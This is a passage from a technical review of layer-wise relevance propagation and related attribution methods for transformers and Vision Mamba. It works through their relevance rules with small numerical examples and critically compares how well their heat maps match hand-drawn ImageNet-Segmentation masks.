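The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output and the bias adds 2, so the output is 12. If the output has relevance 6, the inputs receive 3 and 2, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. An activation function such as ReLU or GELU has one input and one output, so LRP passes the relevance through unchanged.

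Without biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the class score. This property is called conservation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that it can be used to check a program, because the sums should match when all biases are set to zero. But conservation constrains only the total, so a rule that gave all the relevance to the top left patch of every photograph would also satisfy it.

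The proportional rule can produce negative relevance. If three inputs contribute 6, 4 and −5 to an output of 5, and the output's relevance is also 5, the rule assigns them relevances of 6, 4 and −5. A common variant ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones, which gives 3, 2 and 0. According to Arras and colleagues, the proportional rule has worked well on text, while variants that treat positive contributions differently are better suited to the convolutional layers of image models.

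### Residual connections and products

LRP can treat a residual connection as a linear layer whose weights are all 1. The proportional rule then produces the oversized credits described earlier. For example, if the path around the block carries u = 10 and the block outputs v = −9, a relevance of 1 at their sum is split into 10 for u and −9 for v.

Chefer and colleagues correct this with a normalisation step. Let U and V be the total relevance that the proportional rule gives to each side, and R the relevance that arrived from above. Every entry on the two sides is then rescaled as follows:

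$$\bar R^u_j=\frac{R^u_j}{U}\cdot\frac{|U|}{|U|+|V|}\cdot R,\qquad \bar R^v_k=\frac{R^v_k}{V}\cdot\frac{|V|}{|U|+|V|}\cdot R$$

In the example, U is 10, V is −9 and R is 1, so u receives 10/19 and v receives 9/19. The two shares add up to 1, and neither side's total can exceed the relevance that arrived. However, the step discards the sign of V, so the block's output receives almost as much positive relevance as the path around it, even though it lowered the sum from 10 to 1.

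The same step applies when attention weights are multiplied by values. In the earlier example of a weight of 0.2 and a value of 10, it reduces each factor's credit from 2 to 1. It always splits the total equally between the two factors of a matrix product, because the proportional rule gives both the same total.

Arras and colleagues regard this conservation as artificial because the propagation rule violates conservation and a later step restores the total. They left the method out of their comparison for this reason and because Achtibat and colleagues had observed numerical instabilities.

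### Transformer Attribution step by step

Chefer and colleagues' Transformer Attribution uses these rules to weight the attention tables of each layer, and then combines the tables much as rollout does. The procedure for one class is:

1. Set the relevance of the chosen class to 1 and that of every other class to 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through each linear layer, counting only positive contributions, including those of a negative input with a negative weight.
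3. At every residual addition and matrix product, pass relevance to both sides and normalise it.
4. For each attention head, take the relevance that reaches its table of attention weights and multiply it, entry by entry, by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights.
5. Set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix to account for the residual connection.
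6. Multiply the resulting matrices of all layers and read off the [CLS] row.

With H heads, B blocks, and block 1 nearest the output, steps 4 to 6 are

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(b)}_h\odot R^{(b)}_h\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

Take a model with two blocks, one head, and the tokens [CLS], "drags" and "superb". Suppose that in the block nearest the output, the [CLS] row has relevance 0.1 for "drags" and 0.3 for "superb", and that the gradients for the positive class are −1 and 1. The products are −0.1 and 0.3. Removing the negative one and adding the identity gives the row (1, 0, 0.3), assuming that the product for [CLS] itself is zero. If the other block's rows are (1.1, 0, 0.2) for [CLS] and (0, 0.1, 1.2) for "superb", the final scores are

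$$1\cdot(1.1,0,0.2)+0.3\cdot(0,0.1,1.2)=(1.1,\,0.03,\,0.56)$$

"Superb" receives 0.56 and "drags" only 0.03.

The method propagates relevance through the whole network but uses it only to weight the attention tables, so the heat map doesn't show the relevance that arrives at the input. Relevance is conserved during the backward pass, but the final scores don't add up to the class score because step 5 removes negative values and adds the identity matrix.

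### What the ablation shows

An earlier method, from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), stops the propagation much sooner. To find which attention heads matter, it passes relevance back only as far as the layer whose heads are being studied. Voita and colleagues used the results to remove unimportant heads. Chefer and colleagues call this method partial LRP. To compare it with their own, they took relevance from the attention block nearest the output. The resulting map has the same weakness as raw attention because it relies on a single late layer. Chefer and colleagues also found that LRP and partial LRP produce nearly the same map whichever class they explain.

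Chefer and colleagues then removed parts of Transformer Attribution to see which ones matter. In the table, mIoU is the overlap between the heat map and the object's outline. The other two columns show the area under the classifier's accuracy curve as the researchers removed pixels, starting with the highest-scoring (lower is better) or the lowest-scoring (higher is better). All values are percentages.

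| Version | mIoU | Highest scores removed first | Lowest scores removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Only the second block from the input | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |
| Partial LRP | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |

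The version of the method that uses only the block nearest the output beats raw attention and partial LRP, which use the same block. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the method's advantage comes from combining relevance with attention gradients, not from multiplying the layers together. The comparison with raw attention clearly supports this, since the single-block version accounts for 13.6 of the full method's 15.6-point gain in mIoU. The comparison with partial LRP supports it less clearly, since the single-block version accounts for only half of the full method's 4.0-point lead.

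The ablation also lacks a version that keeps the gradients but replaces the relevance scores with plain attention weights. That version is essentially the later generic attention method, which performed about as well, so there is only weak evidence that the relevance scores are needed.

### Treating attention and normalisation as constants

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, took a different approach and looked for rules that conserve relevance without a later correction. They started from a connection between LRP and Gradient×Input. In a linear layer, let g_j be the gradient of the class score at output j, so that Gradient×Input gives this output the relevance R_j = z_j g_j. By the chain rule, the gradient at input i is Σ_j w_ij g_j. Multiplying by the input gives

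$$R_i=z_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j=\sum_j\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Gradient×Input can be seen as a form of LRP that uses the proportional rule with ε set to zero, so one can check layer by layer whether it conserves relevance. Ali and colleagues found two places in a transformer where it does not.

The first is the attention head. A head outputs weighted averages y_j = Σ_i x_i p_ij, where the weights p_ij themselves depend on the tokens. A token's vector therefore influences the output both through its content and through the weights, and Gradient×Input adds up both effects. If q stands for the inputs of the softmax, x′ for the tokens that supply the queries, and both q and x average to zero under the attention weights, then

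$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The last term breaks conservation whenever it is nonzero, which is likely in practice because q is computed from x and so tends to vary with it. As a result, some heads can receive too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

Layer normalisation causes a more severe failure. It divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. The gradient in that direction is close to zero, and the Gradient×Input scores nearly cancel. Ignoring the learned scale and shift that follow, the relation is

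$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here ε is the small constant that keeps the layer from dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance remains. BERT normalises after each residual addition, so every path to the input goes through this step.

Ali and colleagues' solution is to treat the attention weights and the denominator in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations are then linear, so the proportional rule applies. For attention it becomes

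$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

Ali and colleagues tested conservation by comparing the sum of the input scores with the output score on two transformers, one that classified the sentiment of short film reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits. The new rules kept the two numbers close, and the researchers attribute the small gaps to biases. With plain Gradient×Input on the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output. Most of the practical benefit appears to come from the normalisation rule. When the researchers restored the words of the film reviews in order of relevance, the normalisation rule alone raised the score from 0.847 to 0.907, the attention rule alone raised it to 0.855, and both together raised it to 0.908.

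The attention rule assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so the resulting map can show which information the model moved but not why the model attended to it. For example, in "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", the word "but" might lead a model to attend more to "superb". The rule assigns "but" no relevance for that effect, although the word can still receive relevance for the content it contributes.

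The published rules also did not cover the whole network at first. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues' own, had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward networks, and that the first implementation they know of for a complete transformer appeared in 2023.

### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) lets relevance flow through the attention weights again. When two quantities are multiplied, it splits the relevance equally between them. When an attention head sums many such products, AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between its two factors.

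The relevance assigned to the attention weights next has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation around the actual input. For softmax inputs x_i, outputs s_i and output relevances R_{s_i}, this gives

$$R_{x_i}=x_i\Big(R_{s_i}-s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

The softmax inputs are products of queries and keys, so the method splits their relevance equally between the two. It then passes that relevance back to the tokens that produced the queries and keys. In the film review, "but" can now receive relevance for directing attention to "superb".

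However, the softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Suppose the softmax turns inputs of 2 and 0 into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing, so about three quarters of the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. The softmax outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and it is reasonable not to credit those weights to any input.

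Whether relevance should flow to the queries and keys depends partly on what the explanation is for. Ali and colleagues' rule may be enough for a user who wants to know which words supplied the evidence, and it avoids the loss at the softmax. Only AttnLRP can also show which words directed the model to that evidence. Performance has not settled the choice, because Arras and colleagues found that, on a grammar task, AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 models but Ali and colleagues' rules did better on GPT-2.

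### Running the rules as a modified Gradient×Input

A program can apply all these rules explicitly by replacing the backward calculation of every layer. LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), the software that accompanies AttnLRP, can do this, although its documentation describes the explicit version as slow. A simpler approach changes a few operations in the forward pass and leaves the backward calculation to standard software. These changes alter the model's gradients but not its output. Multiplying the new gradients by the input gives the LRP scores.

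The main tool is an instruction that programmers call "detach", which makes the software treat a number as a constant when it computes gradients. Ali and colleagues need only two detach operations, one for the attention weights and one for the denominator in layer normalisation. Arras and colleagues prove that the same approach works for the remaining rules, including those of AttnLRP. With square brackets marking the detached part, the replacements are

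$$g(x)\;\rightarrow\;x\left[\frac{g(x)}{x}\right],\qquad ab\;\rightarrow\;\tfrac12ab+\left[\tfrac12ab\right]$$

The replacement on the left is for an activation function g. For example, at an input of −1, GELU outputs about −0.16 and has a gradient of about −0.08. Gradient×Input therefore gives the input a relevance of +0.08 times the gradient from above, which has the wrong sign, since the output's relevance is −0.16 times that gradient. Treating the ratio of output to input, 0.16, as a constant gives the input exactly the relevance of the output.

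The replacement on the right halves the gradient of each factor in a product, which implements AttnLRP's equal split. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already Gradient×Input. Linear layers also need no change. The method no longer divides by a layer's output, so it does not need the constant ε, which stabilises the explicit rule but can distort the scores.

Arras and colleagues found this approach to be 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the explicit implementation of AttnLRP on BERT-base, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Both approaches produce a heat map with one forward and one backward pass.

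### LibraGrad: correcting the gradients for other methods

If relevance rules amount to corrected gradients, other gradient methods can use the corrected gradients too. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, build on this idea. Their criterion, FullGrad-completeness, resembles conservation but also counts the biases. A function f with input x and biases b_i is complete if

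$$f(x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot x+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\cdot b_i$$

Convolutional networks with ReLU satisfy this almost everywhere, because they behave like a linear function plus a constant in a small region around each input. The sum of two complete functions is also complete, so a residual connection preserves the total.

Multiplication and division do not preserve completeness. For f(x) = x·x at x = 3, the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18. Mehri and colleagues prove that the gradient times the input is always twice the output for a product of two complete functions, and zero for a quotient of them. For instance, 2x/x always equals 2, so its gradient is zero. Layer normalisation involves a division, which explains the collapse that Ali and colleagues found.

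Mehri and colleagues offer two ways to correct the gradients of a product. If both factors are complete, one can scale their gradients by fractions that add up to 1, such as a half each. If only one factor is complete, one can block the gradient through the other. Attention weights come out of a softmax, which is not complete, so LibraGrad sends the whole gradient through the values. This also explains why AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax, since it sends half the relevance down the path that LibraGrad blocks.

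For a standard transformer, the rules of the three methods are as follows:

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights times values | All relevance to the values | Half to each | All gradient to the values |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Taylor expansion | Receives no gradient |
| Layer normalisation | Denominator constant | Denominator constant | Denominator constant |
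| GELU | Ordinary gradient in early versions | Relevance passes through unchanged | Gate constant, which has the same effect |

LibraGrad's attention and normalisation rules are therefore the same as Ali and colleagues'. Its main additions are the theory and the wider use. Mehri and colleagues applied the corrected gradients to Grad-CAM, generic attention, AttCAT and several other methods. They also added a rule for feed-forward networks that multiply two branches, and ran LibraGrad on MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention.

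Their results also show that relevance scores can sum to the correct total and still perform poorly. In a patch-removal test on four image collections, where a higher score is better, LibraGrad raised the average for Gradient×Input only from 37.0 to 38.1, still below raw attention's 43.1. On one collection, of X-rays, the score fell from 25.5 to 21.6, which does not fit the paper's claim of universal improvement. LibraGrad raised the average for FullGrad+ far more, from 48.1 to 62.8, the best result in the test. FullGrad+ adds up Gradient×Input scores from every layer, along with those of the biases, so the scores in its final map generally do not sum to the class score, even though LibraGrad uses conservation to correct the gradients.

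### PA-LRP: relevance for positions

In ViT and BERT, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a content vector E and a position vector P, so an LRP method needs a way to handle the relevance that belongs to P. Suppose that one entry of E is 3, the same entry of P is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 0.8. The proportional rule gives 0.6 to the content and 0.2 to the position. A method that reports only the content's share loses the 0.2.

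*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that ignoring the position vectors in this way violates conservation. This is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that relevance was nearly conserved, because they counted the sum of content and position as the input.

PA-LRP, the method that Bakish and colleagues propose, makes each input a pair of a token and its position. For position vectors added at the start, it uses the proportional rule:

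$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon}$$

where z_i is the sum of the two vectors. The rule works in the same way whether the model learned its position vectors or computes them from sine and cosine functions.

Many recent language models, including Llama, use rotary encodings instead. These leave the input vectors unchanged and rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. PA-LRP therefore keeps a separate position input for each layer. It uses AttnLRP to compute the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, then assigns half of it to the rotation. This wouldn't work with Ali and colleagues' attention rule, because that rule assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

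Finally, PA-LRP adds up the positive relevance of each token's content and of its position across all layers. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for rotary encodings conserve relevance. However, this last step discards negative values, and the softmax rule from AttnLRP does not strictly preserve the total, so the scores in the heat map need not sum to the class score.

In the examples that Bakish and colleagues show, adding position relevance makes the maps less fragmented and helps them cover more of the object. They also construct a simplified task that depends heavily on position, for which the existing rules give unfaithful explanations. There is a strong case for including position in such a task, but the combined score is harder to interpret for a photograph, because a patch can score highly because of its location rather than its content. Covering the patch with grey would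 remove its content but leave its position vector in place.

### Attention designs without established rules

These methods were developed mostly for standard softmax attention. Of the seven vision transformers in their comparison, Nishankar and colleagues could report AttnLRP for only one, ViT-B/16. The released software had no specific rules for the attention in the other six:

- Swin, which computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer
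- PVT-v2, which reduces the number of keys and values before computing attention
- MaxViT, which combines attention within blocks with attention across a sparse grid
- MobileViT, which mixes convolutions and attention
- two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a cheaper linear form

The software can fall back on generic rules for these models. Nishankar and colleagues chose not to report results from these rules, because a poor score could mean either that AttnLRP transfers badly or that the software was not really running AttnLRP. Standard LRP in Captum, a widely used attribution library, did not run on these models because it rejected some of their components.

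The gap is probably easier to close for Swin than for EfficientViT. Swin still uses softmax and matrix products within each window, and rules for both exist, so it may mostly lack an implementation. EfficientViT has no softmax, so AttnLRP's softmax rule does not apply. LibraGrad's general results on products and divisions suggest how to derive a rule for EfficientViT's attention, but even a rule that conserves relevance would need testing.

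*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, a method that avoids the need to write code for each architecture. It works on the graph of elementary operations that software records to compute gradients. It starts at the output and generally processes an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. Where part of the calculation has to wait, it passes back a placeholder, called a "promise", and records the steps needed to complete it. A new attention design built from familiar operations would need no special code, although someone still has to choose a rule for each operation.

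## How well do heat maps match hand-drawn object masks?

To compare a heat map with a hand-drawn object mask, researchers treat the heat map as a rough segmentation of the object. The people who draw the masks know nothing about the model or the attribution method, so neither can influence the masks. Many papers on transformers use the same set of photographs for this test, ImageNet-Segmentation.

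### The photographs and the procedure

In *ImageNet Auto-Annotation with Segmentation Propagation*, Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari (2014) originally created the set to check the output of their program, which automatically separates objects from backgrounds in about 500,000 ImageNet photographs of animals and instruments. They drew ten random photographs from each of 446 classes and had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mark the object in each one. After discarding 184 photographs that had no good mask, they released 6,225 masks for 4,276 photographs in 445 classes.

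Each mask marks only object and background, so it shows where the object is but not which parts distinguish its class from similar ones. Animals and instruments also tend to have clear outlines, so results on this set may not carry over to ImageNet classes such as "seashore", whose boundaries are hard to define.

Chefer and colleagues introduced the procedure for transformers that several later papers follow. They label every pixel that scores above the enlarged map's mean as object and the rest as background, then compare these labels with the mask. They report pixel accuracy and mIoU for the labelled pixels. They also report mAP, which uses the original scores and needs no threshold.

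### Pixel accuracy, mIoU and mAP

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the map labels correctly, counting both object and background. Let TP be the number of object pixels that the map marks and FN the number that it misses. Let FP be the number of background pixels that it marks by mistake and TN the number that it correctly leaves unmarked. Then

$$\text{pixel accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

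Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of two regions by the total area that they cover together. The mean IoU, or mIoU, averages this ratio over the object and the background:

$$\text{mIoU}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

For example, take a photograph of 4 by 4 patches in which the object fills four patches. Three possible heat maps, after thresholding, would score as follows:

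| What the map marks | Pixel accuracy | Object IoU | Background IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 object patches and 2 background patches | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1 object patch | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The first two maps have the same pixel accuracy, and even the blank map reaches 0.75 because most of the picture is background. Guillaumin and colleagues consider IoU the better measure for this reason. They calculate it for the object alone, so an empty mask scores zero. mIoU also averages in the background, which brings back part of the problem because the blank map then scores 0.375.

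The map with one marked patch may be the most faithful of the three. For example, a classifier might recognise a bird by its beak, which lies in a single patch. A map that marks only this patch would describe the model correctly, but its mIoU is 0.11 lower than that of a map that also marks two patches of sky.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the scores rank object pixels above background pixels. The usual calculation sorts each photograph's pixels from highest to lowest score and finds, at each object pixel, the share of pixels up to that point that belong to the object. It averages these shares over the object pixels in each photograph, then over all the photographs.

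Average precision depends on how the patches are ranked, as the first map in the table shows. If the three object patches have the highest scores, followed by the two background patches and then the missed object patch, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/6)/4, or about 0.92. If the two background patches have the highest scores instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 4/6)/4, or about 0.53. Both versions mark the same five patches, so their pixel accuracy and mIoU are identical. Average precision also penalizes concentrated maps less. A map with one very high score on the beak can have a perfect average precision if the rest of the bird scores at least slightly higher than the sky.

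### The 2021 comparison on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues compared six methods on ViT-Base in 2021. All values are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

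Transformer Attribution leads on all three measures. It is 6.5 points ahead of rollout in mIoU but only 1.3 points ahead in mAP. Rollout therefore ranks the pixels almost as well, and much of its mIoU deficit seems to come from using a threshold to turn the scores into a mask. Rollout is also slightly ahead of partial LRP in mAP but behind it on the other two measures.

The table includes no random or centred map, so it is hard to tell how much of each score comes from explaining the classifier. If a random map's pixel scores are symmetric noise, thresholding at the mean marks about half of the object and half of the background, which gives an expected pixel accuracy of 50%. The mIoU is then about 31% if the object covers a fifth of the picture and 33% if it covers half. LRP's pixel accuracy of 51.1% and mIoU of 32.9% are therefore about what noise would achieve. This applies to the version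 of LRP that Chefer and colleagues ran, since Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* obtained a considerably higher score from a different implementation.

A centred map would be a harder baseline to beat, because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. Guillaumin and colleagues tested something similar by running GrabCut, which separates an object from its background by colour, always starting from a window in the centre of the picture. GrabCut used no classifier or class information, but it reached a pixel accuracy of 73.4%, almost the same as rollout's 73.5% and well above raw attention, Grad-CAM and LRP.

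GrabCut's IoU for the object alone was 24.0%, so it often missed much of the object or marked too much of the background. This is not an mIoU, but treating the two averages as if they came from a single picture gives an mIoU of very roughly 47%, close to raw attention's 46.4%. The comparison is imperfect because GrabCut follows the colours in each photograph, whereas a fixed central blob would not. Still, it suggests that an mIoU in the forties is weak evidence that a heat map contains any information about the classifier. The three highest-scoring methods score more clearly above this level, though a smooth central blob, thresholded in the same way as the heat maps, would be a fairer test.

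### Swin and the problem of hot corners

The 2021 results come from one model with a [CLS] token and a fixed number of patches. In *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023) tried to extend them to Swin, which has neither. They used the generic attention method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

Swin merges neighbouring patches as the image moves through the network, so the attention tables of different layers have different sizes and the method cannot multiply them directly. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the rows of patches that merge. They also added up each column of the final table instead of reading a [CLS] row, because Swin's classifier uses the average of all final tokens.

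The resulting maps put nearly all the heat in the four corners of the photograph, and their mIoU was only 39.1%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which scaled down the corner patches because of their unusually high variance. Generic attention ignored this step. The researchers therefore divided each column of the attention-gradient table by the standard deviation of the corresponding token before adding the identity matrix:

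$$\bar A_{ij}\;\rightarrow\;\frac{\bar A_{ij}}{\text{std}(x_j)}$$

They also rescaled the table so its entries summed to one, which kept the values from becoming too small. The correction raised Swin's mIoU to 49.4%, and including another layer raised it to 54.2%.

On ViT-Base, the same correction raised generic attention from 58.3% to 63.0%, slightly above the 62.0% that Nguyen and colleagues measured for Transformer Attribution. Chefer and colleagues concluded from patch-removal tests that Transformer Attribution does not need its relevance scores, but against the masks, the simpler generic attention scored 3.6 points lower without the correction. The relevance scores do seem to help here, although dividing by a standard deviation helps at least as much and is far simpler to implement.

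### Vision Mamba compared with a vision transformer

Researchers have also used the same test to compare transformers with models that have no attention tables. Mamba is a layer that processes tokens in sequence and updates an internal state at each one, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Vision Mamba follows the layout of ViT but replaces self-attention with Mamba layers that run in both directions.

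Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, derive a substitute for the missing attention tables. They show that a Mamba layer, leaving out biases and the parts that do not mix tokens, computes

$$Y=HX,\qquad H=W\hat\alpha ZM$$

where X holds the input tokens. The matrix M represents a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, Z the activation function that follows it, α̂ the sequential update and W a gate that scales the output. Since H depends on the input, it plays the same role as a table of attention weights, and entry (i, j) shows how much token j contributes to output i. An earlier formulation used only α̂. With H in place of attention, raw attention, rollout and a counterpart of Transformer Attribution all become available for Vision Mamba.

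Wolf and colleagues compared the small version of Vision Mamba with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

| Method | DeiT-S | Vision Mamba, α̂ only | Vision Mamba, full H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 36.94 | 45.09 | 47.28 |
| Rollout | 47.85 | 51.51 | 58.48 |
| Transformer Attribution or its Mamba counterpart | 60.63 | 54.24 | 62.51 |

Vision Mamba scores higher than DeiT-S with every method when the full H is available. The difference is more than 10 points with raw attention and rollout but 1.9 points with the strongest method. The large gaps therefore seem to be due more to the simple methods working poorly on DeiT-S than to a general advantage of Mamba. Even a large gap would not show that the maps for Vision Mamba are more faithful, because the two models may rely on different parts of the photograph.

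Wolf and colleagues also tested H with parts removed. Leaving out the activation function had almost no effect, but leaving out the gate lowered the mIoU from 62.5% to 55.8%, and leaving out the convolution lowered it to 50.6%. They take this as evidence that H should include the whole layer. That is plausible, since a more complete description of the layer should give better explanations. But they also observe that the convolution smooths the map, and a smoother map fills an object more evenly. Comparing the maps with masks can't show whether the higher score comes from the more complete description or from the smoothing.

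### AttnLRP and PA-LRP on three sizes of DeiT

The 2021 comparison predates the relevance rules in AttnLRP and PA-LRP. Bakish and colleagues tested both methods on three sizes of DeiT to see whether adding relevance for a patch's position makes the heat maps match the masks better.

| Model | Pixel accuracy, AttnLRP | Pixel accuracy, PA-LRP | mIoU, AttnLRP | mIoU, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 72.20 | 72.70 | 50.10 | 51.40 |
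| DeiT-Small | 72.11 | 73.06 | 50.00 | 51.70 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 74.82 | 76.61 | 52.85 | 55.92 |

PA-LRP scores higher in every comparison. The gain in mIoU is 1.3 points on the largest model, 1.7 on the middle one and 3.1 on the smallest. Both methods score best on DeiT-Tiny, so the match with the masks does not improve with the size of the classifier.

The gain probably comes from covering more of the object. In photographs of a snake, a bird and a shark, position relevance by itself spreads across the whole animal. Adding it to AttnLRP's sparser maps would raise the mIoU whether or not the classifier used the added area.

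### Which numbers can be compared

On DeiT-Small, Bakish and colleagues report an mIoU of 50.0% for AttnLRP and 51.7% for PA-LRP, while Wolf and colleagues report 60.6% for Transformer Attribution, a 2021 method, on a DeiT model of the same size. These results don't establish that Transformer Attribution matches the masks better, because Bakish and colleagues do not name the rule they used to turn scores into a mask and did not run Transformer Attribution themselves.

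The threshold alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose the four object patches in the 4 by 4 grid have scores of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and every background patch has a score of 0.1. The mean is about 0.21, so thresholding at the mean marks the four object patches and gives an mIoU of 1. A fixed threshold of 0.5 marks only one of them, and the mIoU falls to 0.525. The average precision is 1 in both cases because the ranking has not changed.

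Papers use different thresholds. *LeGrad* (2024) reports an mIoU of 58.7% on the same 4,276 photographs with a fixed threshold of 0.5. *ViTmiX* (2024) uses Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best separates the scores into a high group and a low group. Neither paper's results should be ranked with those from 2021, even though LeGrad's 58.7% would fall between the scores for partial LRP and Transformer Attribution.

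The result can also depend on which class the map explains. *LeGrad* explains the correct class, but a paper can instead explain the class the model predicted. If the model mistakes a dog for a wolf, a class-specific method may highlight different parts of the animal for each class. The choice does not affect raw attention or rollout.

Scores from different models are not comparable, even when the test procedure is identical. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that its model's cross-attention maps did far better on this test than all six methods from the 2021 table. But the six methods were applied to a different model, BLIP-ViT, and the paper cautions that this is not a direct comparison.

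"IoU" can mean the ratio for the object alone or the average over object and background (mIoU). Guillaumin and colleagues' best program had an object IoU of 57.3%, which isn't directly comparable to Transformer Attribution's mIoU of 62.0%. Pixel accuracy was measured for both, and the program scored 84.4%, nearly five points higher than Transformer Attribution.

Comparisons within one table are therefore the safest. Nguyen and colleagues' ViT-Base results are a partial exception. Their score for Transformer Attribution (61.98%) is almost identical to the 2021 value (61.95%), so it is reasonable to compare their other ViT results with those in the original table.

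### Covering the object or explaining the prediction

The main objection to the test is that it favours maps that cover the whole object, even when the model used only part of it. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that better segmentation does not necessarily mean a better explanation, and includes the test mainly because earlier papers did.

The effect can be severe when a model relies on the background, as the Fisher vector classifier did when it recognised boats by the water. Suppose the boat fills four patches of the 4 by 4 grid and a heat map correctly shows that the model relied on four patches of water. The heat map's object IoU is zero and its background IoU is 0.5, so its mIoU is 0.25. A blank map has an mIoU of 0.375, so it would rank above the heat map that correctly showed the model's reliance on water.

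Thresholding at the mean also penalizes concentrated maps. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 on the object, raising the highest score to 10 lifts the mean from 0.21 to about 0.78. Only one object patch is then above the threshold, and the mIoU falls from 1 to 0.525. A method that correctly found one patch to be far more important than the others would lose nearly half its score. Other tests avoid this penalty, such as the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest score lies on the object, and energy-based measures, which calculate the share of the total score that falls on the object.

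Proponents can reply that the test checks localisation. In a photograph of an animal, most good classifiers probably use the animal for much of their evidence, so a method that consistently puts its heat elsewhere is suspect. The Swin result supports this. The low mIoU led Nguyen and colleagues to look for a cause inside the model, and they improved the score by adding a calculation that the network performs but the method had left out. A difference of one or two points between methods that both find the object is harder to interpret, since a slightly more even spread of heat could account for it.

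Some researchers train segmentation programs with heat maps instead of hand-drawn masks, because class labels are much cheaper to collect than outlines. For them, a map that covers the whole bird is more useful than one that marks only its beak, even if the classifier needed only the beak.

A second defence is that the masks can show whether a method is class-specific. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, a map for "dog" that also covers the cat should score lower. But ImageNet-Segmentation provides little evidence of class-specificity, because its masks mark the main object, which a method can usually find without knowing which class to explain. Rollout is class-agnostic, yet its mIoU is almost 15 points higher than that of Grad-CAM, which is class-specific. Chefer and colleagues support their claim of class-specificity with example pictures of two objects rather than segmentation scores.

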